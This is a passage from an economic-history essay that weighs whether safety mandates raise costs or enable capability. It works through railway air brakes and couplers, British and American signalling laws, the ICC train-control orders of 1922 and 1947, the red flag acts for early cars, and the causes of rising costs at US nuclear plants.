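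The western railroads were the main exception. The Central Pacific, Union Pacific, Santa Fe and Northern Pacific all adopted air brakes for freight early, and by 1891 at least three quarters of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had them. These lines crossed mountains, where brakes are most valuable, and Fishlow infers that the savings seemed to outweigh the cost only there. According to Usselman, common ownership also made it easier for the western companies to act at the same time. Both explanations fit, and in either case these companies bought freight brakes without a law requiring them, so at least some of the people who had to pay seem to have believed the enabling claim.

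### What the 1893 Act required

The Safety Appliance Act of March 1893 gave the railroads until 1 January 1898 to comply. McDonald explains that after that date, every locomotive in interstate traffic needed power brakes on its driving wheels and equipment to work the train's brakes. Every train needed enough braked cars for the driver to control its speed without brakemen using hand brakes. All cars had to have automatic couplers that workers could release without going between the cars. The fine was $100 for each violation. A worker hurt by equipment that broke the law was no longer considered to have accepted the risk merely because he knew about it and kept working.

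Congress didn't specify a particular brake or coupler, and it didn't require brakes on every car. A second Act in 1903 required them on at least half the cars in each train, and the Interstate Commerce Commission raised that minimum to 75% in 1905 and 85% in 1910. Many railroads asked the commission to postpone the original deadline, saying that the depression of the mid-1890s had left them unable to buy brakes, and it gave them until August 1900. By then the equipment was standard, though fitting it to the last cars took most of another decade.

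The Act probably sped up adoption a great deal. In 1891 the commission's statistician rejected the railroads' claim that they were already converting fast enough. In Europe, where Fishlow says adoption was not compulsory, the devices spread slowly. A common deadline also dealt with the problem of freight cars moving between railroads, because each company could expect the others to convert too. Still, Westinghouse had a working freight brake only from late 1887, and nobody knows how many cars would have had one by 1910 without a law. An estimate of what brakes and couplers were worth in 1910 therefore measures the effect of the devices rather than the effect of the Act.

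### Fishlow's $77 million

Fishlow tried to explain why American railroads became so much more productive. He measured total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted sum of labour, capital and fuel, and found that it rose from 43 in 1870 to 100 in 1910. If productivity had stayed at its 1870 level, the traffic of 1910 would have cost about 2.3 times as much to carry. He then asked how much more the railroads would have spent in 1910 without each of several inventions.

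He treated speed as the main benefit of air brakes and automatic couplers. He assumed that with hand brakes and link-and-pin couplers, all trains in 1910 would have run a third slower, so each trip would have taken 50% longer.

| Item | Calculation | Change in annual cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling stock | 3% more equipment, which made up about 20% of capital, on which returns were $821.9 million | +4.9 |
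| Train crews' wages | Half as many hours again, on wages of $227.4 million | +113.7 |
| Fuel | A third less of the two thirds of fuel use that depends on speed, on a bill of $189.0 million | −42.0 |
| Total | | +76.6 |

Railroad receipts in 1910 were $2,812 million, so rates would have had to rise by about 3% to cover this. Fishlow also calculated that the extra time goods spent in transit would have cost only $2.4 million a year, even if the railroads had carried the whole national product.

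One step in the calculation looks wrong, because the extra rolling stock should depend on the share of time freight cars spent in moving trains, which Fishlow put at 16%. If that time grew by half, the railroads would have needed 8% more cars, not 3%. The first item would then be about $13 million and the total about $85 million, which doesn't change the conclusion much.

Fishlow's figures for the other inventions were far larger. Steel rails saved about $479 million, about $200 million of it because they lasted more than ten times as long as iron rails and $279 million because they were stronger. Iron rails could bear locomotives of only about 50 tons, compared with the 70-ton average of 1910, so with iron rails the railroads would have had to run 40% more freight trains. Fishlow assumed that an extra train costs half as much as an average one. By the same method, better locomotive design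 saved $420 million. Freight cars that carried more in proportion to their own weight saved $329 million. Brakes and couplers contributed 6% of the combined savings of about $1.3 billion. They therefore account for roughly 2% to 4% of the whole gain in productivity, depending on how one adjusts for the railroads' fuller use of their track and equipment over the period.

Fishlow's own figures suggest that the equipment was a bargain, although its small contribution to productivity growth is sometimes taken as evidence that it was a burden. He says that the extra cost of the safety appliances was comparable to the railroads' investment in steel rails in the 1870s, which was a little over $80 million. That was a one-time cost, while the $77 million saving was annual. Even if equipping the much larger fleet of 1910 cost twice as much, the devices would have paid for themselves in a few years,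 with a generous allowance for maintenance. In 1890, when railroads carried about a third as much traffic, the saving might have been about $25 million a year, which is still a good return on $80 million.

The $77 million also leaves out the value of improved safety, which was the law's main purpose. Fishlow considered safety only through the railroads' accident losses, which were $50 million in 1910, and decided that any change in them would be too small to matter. If a brakeman crushed his hand and the company paid him nothing, that sum doesn't include the injury. Coupling injuries fell by almost two thirds between 1893 and 1908, and a full accounting would have to put a value on that reduction.

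### How much depends on speed and train length

The supposed one-third reduction in speed matters a great deal, but Fishlow didn't derive it from an experiment. He had found that trains were no faster in 1910 than twenty years earlier. Pennsylvania's railroads reported average freight speeds of 12 to 18 mph in 1888, while the national average in 1920 was 10.3 mph. It seems odd to call speed a device's main benefit if speeds didn't rise after everyone had fitted it.

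Fishlow answered that trains had become much heavier, so hand brakes would have forced them to run more slowly than before. That is reasonable, but it means that the railroads used the better brakes to run heavier trains at the old speed. Part of the benefit was therefore heavier trains, which he said had little to do with the brakes.

Using the corrected figure for rolling stock, brakes and couplers saved about $16 million in 1910 if trains without them would have been 10% slower, and about $191 million if those trains would have been half as fast. The trains would have had to be about 60% slower for the savings to match even the $329 million from better freight cars, so no plausible reduction in speed changes the ranking.

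Fishlow gave three reasons for setting aside longer trains as a possible economic benefit of air brakes and automatic couplers. Automatic couplers were not notably stronger than the old kind. Freight trains had been getting heavier well before most of them had air brakes. And a railroad could run a longer train with hand brakes "without great hazard" by adding trainmen.

However, his estimate includes longer hours for the existing crews but no wages for extra trainmen. If extra brakemen had raised the wage bill by 20%, then with every trip taking half as long again, they would have added another $68 million, nearly doubling his total. When Congress asked supporters of the Act directly, they wouldn't promise that the new equipment would reduce crews, which is some evidence against adding these wages. But the unions were among those supporters, and they had an obvious reason not to promise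 it.

Trains grew heavier before 1890 despite hand brakes, but hand brakes might still have limited their weight later. If they had held the average freight train of 1910 to 80% of its actual weight, the railroads would have needed 25% more trains. Freight expenses were about $1.4 billion, and Fishlow's rule is that an extra train costs half as much as an average one, so the extra trains would have cost $175 million a year, more than twice his estimate for speed.

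Some of that $175 million is already in Fishlow's figures for rails and locomotives, because he credited them with making heavy trains possible. If a heavy train needs strong rails, a powerful engine and good brakes, removing any one of the three loses the saving, so there is no uniquely correct way to divide the credit. Fishlow gave it all to the rails and the engine, which is fair only if hand brakes would have been adequate for the trains of 1910. He acknowledged in a footnote that the growth in trains after 1910 may have needed the earlier improvements in brakes and couplers, so a longer period might change their relative importance.

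### Railwaymen, historians and trains of 200 cars

People who worked with air brakes thought they mattered much more than 3%. A railroad spokesman claimed in 1912 that if the railroads had to depend for one day on the brakes of twenty years earlier, "the business of the country would be practically paralyzed". Fishlow quotes this as an example of exaggeration, but the two men were answering different questions. Taking air brakes off every train overnight would have been a disaster, because the railroads had built their timetables, crews and cars around them. Fishlow was imagining a railroad that had never had them and had adapted in other ways.

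A textbook by the International Correspondence Schools (1913) offers a more careful version of the railwaymen's view. It describes how trains kept getting longer, heavier and faster after the quick-action brake came in, and how each increase made the existing brakes less adequate until engineers improved them. If so, brakes came close to limiting railroads several times, and engineers relaxed the limit each time. A calculation for a single year could easily miss this, because brakes that have just been improved don't appear to be limiting railroads. The school taught people to use air brakes, so it had some interest in presenting them as important.

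The historian Mark Aldrich's view that the new freight equipment raised productivity is compatible with Fishlow's estimate of a $77 million gain. Usselman's disagreement is mostly about why railroads waited. Usselman's later paper, *Patents, Engineering Professionals, and the Pipelines of Innovation* (1999), describes the early railroads as sharing technical information freely because they didn't see themselves as competing on technology. That supports Fishlow's point that managers knew about new devices, although a manager could understand how an air brake worked and still have little idea how much money it would save.

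Today's trains give some idea of what happens over the longer period Fishlow had in mind. The National Academies' *Long Freight Trains* (2024) describes the same delay that caused trouble at Burlington. The air signal still takes time to travel along the pipe, so the front cars brake first and the compression at the front can be extreme. When all the locomotives are at the front, the first coupling also has to pull the whole train, and on a long, heavy train the force can approach what it can bear. This is strong evidence that brakes and couplers can limit train length, although it comes from trains far longer than the fifty-car trains engineers tested in the 1880s.

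Air brakes have also long been prone to running out of air. Warren found that five full applications of the Westinghouse brake on a nine-car train in South Australia reduced the pressure in the tanks from 75 to 25 pounds per square inch, and that refilling them took about six minutes. On a long downhill stretch, a driver who braked carelessly could have little air left when he needed it. In recent tests by the Federal Railroad Administration, the brakes of a 200-car train took three times as long to recharge as those of a 100-car train.

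Railroads get around these limits mainly by placing extra locomotives in the middle or at the rear of the train, which share the pulling and let air in and out of the pipe at several points. Drivers now usually slow their trains with the locomotives' electric motors and keep the air brakes for steep slopes, low speeds and emergencies. The same agency ran a 228-car train this way for 1,300 miles over plains and mountains without any unusual events. However, forces on the couplers peaked at about 400,000 pounds, and forces as low as 135,000 pounds have occasionally caused derailments. The agency wants to investigate further.

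Engineers have also returned to the idea that worked best at Burlington, sending the brake signal by wire. With electronically controlled brakes, every car brakes at once, and drivers can ease the brakes off without releasing them completely. No American freight railroad uses them. According to the National Academies, two large railroads tried them on coal trains and found them too unreliable, and the industry's association says they would add very little safety. The manufacturers are still working on reliability and cost. The new brakes also don't work with the old ones without extensive modification. Freight cars still travel all over North America in other companies' trains, so a railroad that converted its own cars would face much the same difficulty as the Burlington did in 1884.

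## What happened when governments required signals and train control

To judge a mandate such as the Safety Appliance Act, we need to know what companies would have done without it. That is easier to work out for signals than for freight brakes, because regulators in Britain and the United States counted how much equipment the railways already had when governments began to require it.

### Britain's Act of 1889

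On 12 June 1889 a Sunday school excursion train stalled on a hill outside Armagh, Ireland. The crew divided it, and the rear carriages rolled back into the next train, killing 78 people. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the official inquiry concluded that an automatic brake would very probably have prevented the collision. Under the block system, the second train would still have been at Armagh station. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law 79 days after the accident. It let the Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw railway safety, order any company to adopt the block system on its passenger lines, interlock its points and signals, and fit continuous brakes to its passenger trains.

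By then the companies had done most of the interlocking. An essay comparing railway signalling with internet regulation, *Is Lawrence Lessig's concept of "code v law" anticipated by the development...*, gives the Board's figures. The companies had interlocked 40% of about 26,000 connections between passenger lines and other tracks by 1873, and 90% of 38,765 by 1889. They had added about 24,500 interlocked connections in sixteen years, leaving fewer than 4,000 to interlock under the Act.

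Companies had made less progress on brakes. In March 1880, 23% of engines and 28% of carriages had continuous brakes, but many of these did not apply automatically if the train broke apart (Hansard). A minister agreed the next year that only 11% of carriages had automatic brakes of the kind the Board wanted, and that only seven of the ninety companies had adopted them (Hansard, August 1881). By the time of the Act, a very large number of passenger vehicles had continuous brakes but some companies were still "backward", Lord Balfour told the House of Lords (Hansard, August 1889).

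The earlier progress was less voluntary than it looks. A British textbook, *First Principles of Railway Signalling*, explains that from 1842 the Board could postpone the opening of a new line until its inspector was satisfied, and that from 1871 this power clearly covered new stations and junctions on old lines. A quiet new branch might therefore have every modern safeguard while a busy older line had none. From 1873 companies also had to report how much of their track had interlocking and block working. The Board found ways to put pressure on older lines too. According to Hansard, the MP Francis Channing complained in the mid-1880s that when a company needed a bill passed for some other purpose, the Board sometimes held it up until the company agreed to improve its old lines as well. So the 1889 Act had a smaller effect than government pressure as a whole.

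### What British companies said, and how many trains they ran

Most companies at first resisted the block system because they thought it would stop them from running enough trains to meet demand. The objection to interlocking seems to have been mainly the expense, although many large companies were paying dividends of 7% or 8%. After a collision at Walton Junction in 1862, the inspectorate suggested interlocking. The company didn't install it, and another collision happened there five years later. The inspector, Colonel Yolland, wrote that a small sum spent on equipment would have saved the company a very large sum in compensation, as the essay on Lessig recounts.

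Yolland was probably right about Walton Junction, but compensation gave companies only a weak reason to act across a whole network. Channing put it at between a sixth of a penny and a halfpenny for each mile a train ran, out of running costs of between two shillings and sixpence and a little over three shillings. He called this less than 1% of running costs, but his figures give a range of about 0.5% to 1.7%, which is still small.

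Some politicians feared that a mandate would make railways less safe. A parliamentary committee argued in 1873 that companies might do what the law required and then stop looking for improvements. In the debate on the 1889 bill, the MP John Brunner objected to officials choosing the precise form of railway equipment. The Act partly answered both objections by listing what a brake had to do, such as apply itself if the connection failed, and letting companies choose the make. It didn't define the block system. The government dropped its proposals on couplings after what the minister called "very large and persistent opposition" (Hansard, July 1889), so Britain did not get an equivalent of the American coupler law.

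The Act mattered most to companies that had done little. One was the Great Northern Railway of Ireland, which owned the line at Armagh. At the end of 1890 it worked only 14% of its double track and less than 9% of its single track on the absolute block system, under which no train may enter an occupied section. It had put 16 of its 541 miles on the system that year. The Board gave it eighteen months from November 1890 to finish the block system, interlocking and brakes, and authorised it to raise £60,220 for the work, according to Hansard for June 1891. That is about £111 for each mile of its network. To help companies borrow, the Act let them issue debt that ranked equally with or ahead of their existing debt. The Earl of Morley thought this was a very strong power, but supposed that only very poor and small railways would need it.

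By 1898 every double-track line in Britain, about 19,000 kilometres, used the block system. Alfred Mange, an engineer with the Orléans railway in France, described the results in *Note sur l'organisation et le fonctionnement du block system* (1898). He knew of only one company, the English Great Northern, that still kept a minimum time between trains as well, set at eight minutes. The others sent a train as soon as the section ahead was clear. Near the London terminus of the London and North Western, he found trains running three minutes, two minutes and, in one case, one minute apart. On the London, Chatham and Dover, 28 trains reached London on one track between eight and ten in the morning, or 14 an hour, compared with the seven or eight an hour that an eight-minute rule would have allowed.

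Mange's figures are good evidence that a railway could run a great many trains under block working, so the companies' early fears about traffic were wrong, at least where signal boxes stood close together. The figures are not evidence that the Act increased the number of trains, because Mange had no matching count from before the change and several of these lines had used the block system long before 1889.

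Some companies also kept traffic moving by relaxing the rules. Channing said that on lines officially worked under the absolute block system, companies often let a second train into an occupied section after warning the driver. In June 1892, after serious collisions at Birmingham and Leeds, another MP asked about a bell signal used to tell the previous signalman that the section was clear but the station beyond it was blocked. The minister replied, according to Hansard, that the Board had never approved this signal and that its inspectors had protested several times about how companies used it. He added that the Act did not require absolute block working, because the Board could allow exceptions in each order. A figure of 100% for block working therefore doesn't mean that companies always kept trains a full section apart.

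### American signals before any general order

American railroads had no equivalent of the 1889 Act, but many installed signals anyway. The Interstate Commerce Commission's *Block-Signal Systems and Appliances for the Automatic Control of Railway Trains* (1907) counted 48,743 miles of line under the block system in September 1906. Almost all companies with heavy passenger traffic used it on at least some of their lines. Most of the companies that didn't use it had light traffic, and the only specific reasons managers gave for going without were very light traffic and being unable to afford it.

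The Commission thought the block system could raise capacity as well as prevent collisions. It wrote that trains could safely follow each other two minutes apart at full speed under a well-run block system, but had to stay five to ten minutes apart without one unless they were going very slowly. That is 30 trains an hour instead of 6 to 12, or two and a half to five times as many. The Commission added that this could delay a railroad's spending on extra tracks.

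However, most of the signalled mileage could not have handled close to 30 trains an hour. Automatic signals covered only 6,827 miles. On the other 86%, signalmen passed messages from one station to the next, usually by telegraph, and the stations were typically three miles apart or more. A train at 30 mph takes six minutes to cover three miles, so at that speed such a line could take at most ten trains an hour in each direction. That is no more than the old time intervals allowed, and may be fewer. The companies that had said block working would limit their traffic were right about lines like these.

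A railroad could shorten the sections by hiring more signalmen, but that was expensive. The Commission estimated that a signal cabin cost $500 to build and $1,200 to $1,500 a year to run, or $400 to $500 a year per mile of line with cabins three miles apart. Automatic signals cost $1,500 to $3,000 per mile of double track to install, but each signal cost only $75 to $125 a year to maintain. Running trains five minutes apart required signals no more than two miles apart, and the Commission said railroads by then generally regarded automatic signals as the only suitable kind for such service.

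The cheapest version of the block system cost very little. A railroad that already had telegraph operators at its stations could add a wire for about $30 a mile and a signal for $75 or less at each station. One company's wage bill for operators rose by less than 5%. But railroads that economised this way usually had to let freight trains into occupied sections at slow speed at least part of the time. The Commission said that this was not really block signalling. It protected passenger trains but let freight traffic continue much as before, so these companies gave up some of the system's safety to keep their capacity.

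The benefits are hard to measure from the railroads' own records. The Interstate Commerce Commission asked every company whether signals had saved money, reduced collisions or increased capacity, and many managers avoided giving a definite answer. One company reported that its collision costs had fallen by 45% between 1896 and 1906 despite much heavier traffic. The manager of another large system called automatic signals one of the best investments it had made. But managers who were pleased with their signals may have been more likely to reply. Railroads also mostly installed signals where traffic was already heavy, so comparing lines with and without signals would make it look as if signals had created that traffic.

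The safety evidence is somewhat better. Of 160 serious train collisions in the two years to July 1906, 13 happened under the telegraph block system and seven under automatic signals, although these systems covered most of the busiest lines. In Britain, where almost every line used the block system, railway workers died in collisions and derailments at about one-fortieth of the American rate. Signals can't account for all of that difference. The Commission noted that the average British signalman had five to 25 years' experience, while American signalmen often had six months to two years of informal instruction.

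The Commission had been asking Congress since 1903 to require the block system on passenger lines. It acknowledged one argument against this, that many railroads were making fair progress without compulsion. Congress did not pass the law. By 1946, automatic signals covered 75% of the track where passenger trains ran at 60 mph or more, and manual block systems covered another 8%, according to *Signaling Order Issued by ICC* (1947), an article in the trade journal Railway Signaling.

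### Automatic stops and the order of 1922

Railroads were much slower to adopt train control, and in 1907 the Commission thought they had a good reason. Automatic stops need a spare section of track beyond the stop signal. The Commission expected this to cause "a very decided reduction" in capacity, and in extreme cases to force a railroad to build more track. In Forster's later example, the same margin reduced the line's capacity by about a sixth.

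One design avoided the problem by letting the driver cancel the stop. It applied the brakes at the caution signal, well before the danger, so an alert driver could release them and continue to the usual stopping place. But it protected the train only if the driver failed to respond, for example because he was asleep or dead. A driver who cancelled the stop and then misjudged his braking could still have a collision.

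In 1920 Congress gave the Commission power to order train control, and in 1922 the Commission ordered 49 railroads to each equip at least one passenger division, a stretch of line under one local manager. Later orders added more. Yet a generation later, train stops, train control and cab signals covered less than a tenth of American passenger track. Railroads installed automatic block signals widely without a general federal order, but rarely extended train control far beyond what the Commission required. We would expect this pattern if signals often paid for themselves through extra traffic and train control usually didn't.

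### The order of 1947

In June 1947 the Commission ordered railroads to install a block system wherever passenger trains ran at 60 mph or more, or freight trains at 50 mph or more. Wherever any train ran at 80 mph or more, they also had to install train stops, train control or continuous cab signals. They had until the end of 1951 for the block system and the end of 1952 for the rest. Any railroad could avoid the order by running its trains more slowly. Commissioner Mitchell supported the order but called its requirements "rather drastic".

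The Commission's figures fit poorly with the strong form of the enabling claim, which depends on operators running trains more slowly when they lack safety equipment. Passenger trains were running at 80 mph or more on 33,015 miles of track, and 80% of that track had no train stop, train control or cab signals. They were running at 60 mph or more on 19,550 miles with no block system, relying on timetables and written orders. The engines and track made these speeds possible, and many managers ran trains at them without waiting for the safety equipment.

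The Commission estimated that the order would require a block system on 18,586 more miles and one of the other devices on 27,156. Six large railroads supplied costs. Automatic block signals averaged about $6,000 a mile on single-track lines, or around $110 million for 18,586 miles. The simplest train control cost $400 to $700 a mile where block signals already existed, or $11 million to $19 million for 27,156 miles. Cab signals cost $4,000 to $5,000 a mile, or $109 million to $136 million for the same distance. Equipment on each locomotive was extra, usually a little over $2,000. Before equipping any locomotives, the order could have cost from around $120 million to $250 million, depending largely on which device the railroads chose. Manual block systems would have been cheaper to install but needed more staff.

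Companies had 60 days to ask for changes. Railway Signaling's *Railroads Request Relief From the I.C.C. Signal Order* (1947) summarised their petitions, including these:

| Railroad | Its estimate of the cost | What it asked for or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago & North Western | $16 million | Indefinite postponement, or permission to continue as before |
| Missouri Pacific | $9.5 million for 2,693 miles | Six more months to respond, while it tested slower running |
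| Rock Island | $9.1 million | Permission to keep some fast trains without new equipment |
| Burlington | $6.4 million for 682 miles of train control or cab signals | Exemption |
| Union Pacific | $3.2 million for cab signals | Permission to run some trains at up to 90 mph |
| Santa Fe | $2.65 million for train stops on 2,611 miles | Equip its fastest main lines, and slow trains or seek exceptions elsewhere |
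| Illinois Central | $2.1 million | Exemption, since only five of its trains were fast enough to be affected |

These companies wanted relief, so they had an incentive to give high estimates. The Burlington also said that simple train stops would cost only $128,740, a fiftieth of its main estimate. That figure, about $190 a mile, is well below the other railroads' estimates and may be a misprint. Even so, the cost clearly varied greatly with the type of equipment. Several companies asked to equip only the locomotives that pulled their fastest trains, which would have reduced the cost further.

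The Colorado & Southern argued most directly from costs and benefits. It had had seven collisions in seven and a half years, and estimated that block signals might have saved an average of $5,975, less than 8% of the yearly cost of maintaining and operating automatic signals. By its own figures, the company was probably right not to buy them. But a small railroad can go many years without a disaster and then have one that costs more than all its earlier accidents combined, so seven collisions are a poor guide to the risk.

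The Santa Fe's petition suggests that a safety mandate can reduce capability by using up money a company had set aside for something else. The company was installing centralized traffic control, which lets one dispatcher set the points and signals over a long stretch of line so that a single track can carry more trains. It asked for a year's delay to finish 185 miles of this work, at a cost of $4.5 million. It also said it would have to postpone similar projects in California indefinitely to pay for what the Commission required. Centralized traffic control also makes railways safer, so the order may have replaced a project that improved both safety and capacity with one that improved only safety.

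### Did the order slow American trains?

Slowing trains down could also cost a railroad money. The Missouri Pacific ran one streamlined train, the Colorado Eagle, each day in each direction between St. Louis and Denver. Keeping it at full speed as far as Pueblo would require $1.4 million to $2.9 million of equipment. Slowing it down could leave too little time to clean and service the train between trips, and the company would then have to buy another. The company also thought slower schedules would often be impractical if its competitors kept their existing ones.

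The petitions don't show how much track the railroads eventually equipped, but the Santa Fe's plan gives some idea of the choice they faced. The Santa Fe had more than 6,000 miles of track with speeds of 80 mph or more, and it planned to put train stops on about 43% of that. Trains on most of the rest would have to slow down if the Commission refused the exceptions the railroad wanted. The Santa Fe planned to leave that track unequipped even though it ran some of the fastest long-distance trains in the country and presumably had more to gain from the equipment than most railroads.

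Passenger travel by rail was also falling steeply after its wartime peak, as people turned to cars and aircraft. That alone could have persuaded railroads to spend less on fast trains. The speeds they chose help separate the two explanations. A company losing passengers might settle on 75 mph or 70, or cancel the train, but it would have no particular reason to choose 79. Yet 79 mph became the standard American limit on lines with ordinary signals, which is hard to explain without an order that took effect at 80. The Texas & Pacific was already treating 79 mph as the dividing line in its 1947 petition.

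The order therefore probably lowered top speeds on many lines. It had a smaller effect on journey times, because trains that could briefly reach 90 mph ran more slowly for much of the trip. Falling demand probably increased the order's effect on speeds, because a railroad with emptying trains had less reason than one with full trains to pay a few thousand dollars a mile to keep its schedule. Since the two causes worked together, we can't simply divide the slowdown between them.

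The order's effect on capability also depends on the line. A railroad that paid to install train stops could keep running at 90 mph, with better protection. Otherwise, it had to give up speeds its trains had been reaching every day.

### Train control today

The most expensive American mandate came in 2008, after a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a stop signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress required positive train control, which acts before the driver passes the signal, on main lines that carry passengers or certain dangerous chemicals. By the end of 2020, five years after the original deadline, railroads had it working on all of the roughly 57,500 miles required. In its 2010 rule, the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that over twenty years the system would cost between $9.5 billion and $13.2 billion and bring safety benefits worth between $440 million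 and $674 million, so the cost was about 20 times the safety benefit. The estimate left out operating savings, which some supporters expected and the railroads disputed.

Positive train control also meets the old requirement for trains running faster than 79 mph. Passenger trains between Chicago and St. Louis began running at up to 110 mph in 2023, after an upgrade costing nearly $2 billion. Most of that money was spent on track, level crossings, trains and other things besides train control. Train control was necessary for the higher speed but not sufficient.

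Britain has a similar rule at a higher speed. British Rail designed its InterCity 225 trains of the late 1980s for 140 mph, but they have been limited to 125 mph in ordinary service because drivers can't rely on lineside signals at higher speeds. The European Train Control System shows the permitted speed in the cab and brakes the train if the driver exceeds it, so it can remove this obstacle. It adds less capacity if the railway keeps the old signals, because those signals still determine how far apart most trains must be.

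City railways provide the clearest gains in traffic. After London Underground replaced the signals on its Jubilee line with automatic train control in 2011, it raised the peak service from 24 trains an hour to 30, a 25% increase, using the same trains. The line already had enough demand to fill the added services.

New York's subway had the opposite experience. In 1995 a train on the Williamsburg Bridge passed a stop signal. The train stop applied the brakes as designed, but the train still hit the one ahead, killing the driver. Engineers had spaced the signals in 1918 for lighter and slower trains, so there was no longer enough room to stop. Moving signals throughout the system would have been slow and expensive, so the operator reduced its trains' acceleration and used more signals that force drivers to slow down. These changes restored some of the safety margin by making the trains slower.

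## Cases from cars, nuclear power, medicines, aircraft and lifts

Railways could be a special case, because trains need a long distance to stop and can't steer around obstacles. We therefore also test the two claims against the histories of cars, nuclear power, medicines, aircraft and lifts. For each, we ask what a rule or device changed, how large the effect was, and what else could explain it.

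### Cars and the red flag

Britain regulated powered road vehicles before anybody had built a practical petrol car. The Locomotive Act of 1861 limited them to 10 mph in the country and 5 mph in towns. In 1865 Parliament lowered the limits to 4 and 2 mph and required a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament was targeting steam traction engines, which weighed many tons, broke up roads and frightened horses.

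In 1878 Parliament dropped the general requirement for a flag, but somebody still had to walk in front of the vehicle, at a reduced distance of 20 yards. The 1896 Act exempted vehicles under three tons from the walker and the 4 mph limit. It did not free motorists from the flag, contrary to popular belief, as Montgomery explains in *A red flag for one of motoring's most persistent myths*. The new limit was 14 mph, though the Revs Institute, a motoring archive, notes that most places immediately cut it to 12.

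Accounts of the damage differ widely. The Independent (2015) quotes a writer who thought the 1865 Act "effectively stopped innovation in powered road transport" for more than 25 years. The Buchanan Report's *The growth of motor traffic* (1963) says only that the Acts kept the car from becoming established for a few years. The dates fit Buchanan's account better. Karl Benz patented his car in 1886, and the first one reached British roads in 1888, so the Acts could have held back petrol cars for ten years at most. They may have held back light steam carriages for longer. In France, Amédée Bollée built several in the 1870s that went much faster than 4 mph, although he sold few of them.

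Other countries show roughly what Britain lost. French companies were selling petrol cars by 1891, five years before the British law changed. The United States had no national law like Britain's, yet its first car company made only 13 cars in 1896. By 1903 British factories were making about 9,000 cars a year, compared with 7,000 in Germany and 30,000 in France. These figures fit a delay of around five years, but the Acts may not explain all of it. The promoter Harry Lawson bought up the main patents in the mid-1890s and tried to collect royalties from the whole British industry until he lost a court case in 1901.

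The Acts also gave makers no reason to fit better brakes, because the limit was 4 mph however good a car's brakes were. By the stopping formula used earlier for trains, a car that slowed by 1 mph every second could have stopped within 60 yards from nearly 16 mph. The regulations that followed the 1896 Act required every car to have two independent brakes and raised the limit to 12 mph.

### Nuclear power

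People who make the cost claim often cite American nuclear power. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that a kilowatt of capacity cost roughly $1,000 in the 1960s and nearly $11,000 in plants finished after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down. These "overnight" costs exclude interest. Construction times rose from five years or less to more than twelve.

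Safety rules multiplied over the same period, but plant costs were already rising before most of those rules existed. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report from March 1968 that estimated the previous year's cost increase at 15% to 20%. Wages and materials accounted for about six percentage points, and the other causes included higher borrowing costs and longer schedules.

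Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the causes in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. They found that costs rose even when companies repeated a standard design. For three of the four most common American designs, the first plant was the cheapest. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. New safety rules created some of this work. Repeated design changes, late drawings and poor morale also contributed, according to the government database behind the figures.

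The researchers then modelled in detail the plant's containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site, about another 30% to research and design changes, and the remaining 40% to work getting slower for other reasons. From 1976 to 1987, the amount of steel and concrete a worker installed per hour fell by 40% to 50%, several times the decline in construction generally. Interviews with workers suggested that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because materials or tools were missing, work areas were overcrowded, or crews got in each other's way.

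The 30% for safety interference is a rough figure, because the researchers had to judge how much of the slowdown to attribute to each cause, and the containment building makes up only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost. It probably also understates the effect of everything done for safety, because the researchers counted the biggest design change as research and development. That change was a steel shell five times as thick, part of a Westinghouse reactor that can cool itself in an emergency with less help from its operators.

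Another approach is to compare plants that had the same regulator. In government cost models for 1987, a well-run plant cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months, while a typical one cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. The typical plant cost 74% more under the same rules. With interest, the gap was $1.31 billion. In *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) used a model to attribute 41% of this gap to design and management, 26% to construction subcontractors, 22% to the regulator and 11% to equipment suppliers. They assumed that the regulator caused all the rework from unfinished designs, but builders sometimes choose to start before the design is finished, so 22% may be too high. However, the comparison misses any cost that the rules imposed on both plants, which could be much larger.

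Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). They found that the American cost increase was exceptional and that South Korea's costs fell. The Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear research group where two of the three worked, points out that a single utility designs, builds and runs all of South Korea's plants. It also cites St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and still took only six years to build.

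Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries with falling costs in the modern era, and that its figures came from the utility and were unaudited. They also objected to leaving out interest. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that interest made up about 35% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. If two such plants had the same overnight cost, the later one would therefore have cost 86% more in total. Long delays and the high interest rates of the time each explain part of that difference. In *Apples and oranges* (2017), Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip replied that their critics had confused trends in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final costs. Both sides accept that Three Mile Island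 raised costs, partly through new rules, but Koomey and colleagues add that 40% of American cancellations came before the accident.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to speed up its licensing decisions (Executive Order 14300). The NRC made its first major change to the reactor rules under the order in October 2026, letting companies use test results from military and Energy Department reactors, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). A week later it set a target of about a year for most contested hearings, which had often taken several years, and six months for the simplest. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026) notes that applicants still have to meet the same standards. In November the commission also narrowed what its independent safety committee reviews, according to Newsroom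 America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role* (2026).

The commission published the larger changes as proposals this summer and autumn. They include a 553-page rewrite of the licensing rules, which Patel (2026) describes in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, and a September proposal to remove requirements the commission considers outdated. Faster licensing should reduce delay before construction and may reduce late design changes. It won't get tools to workers on time, so it would probably reverse less than half of the cost increase.

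### Medicines

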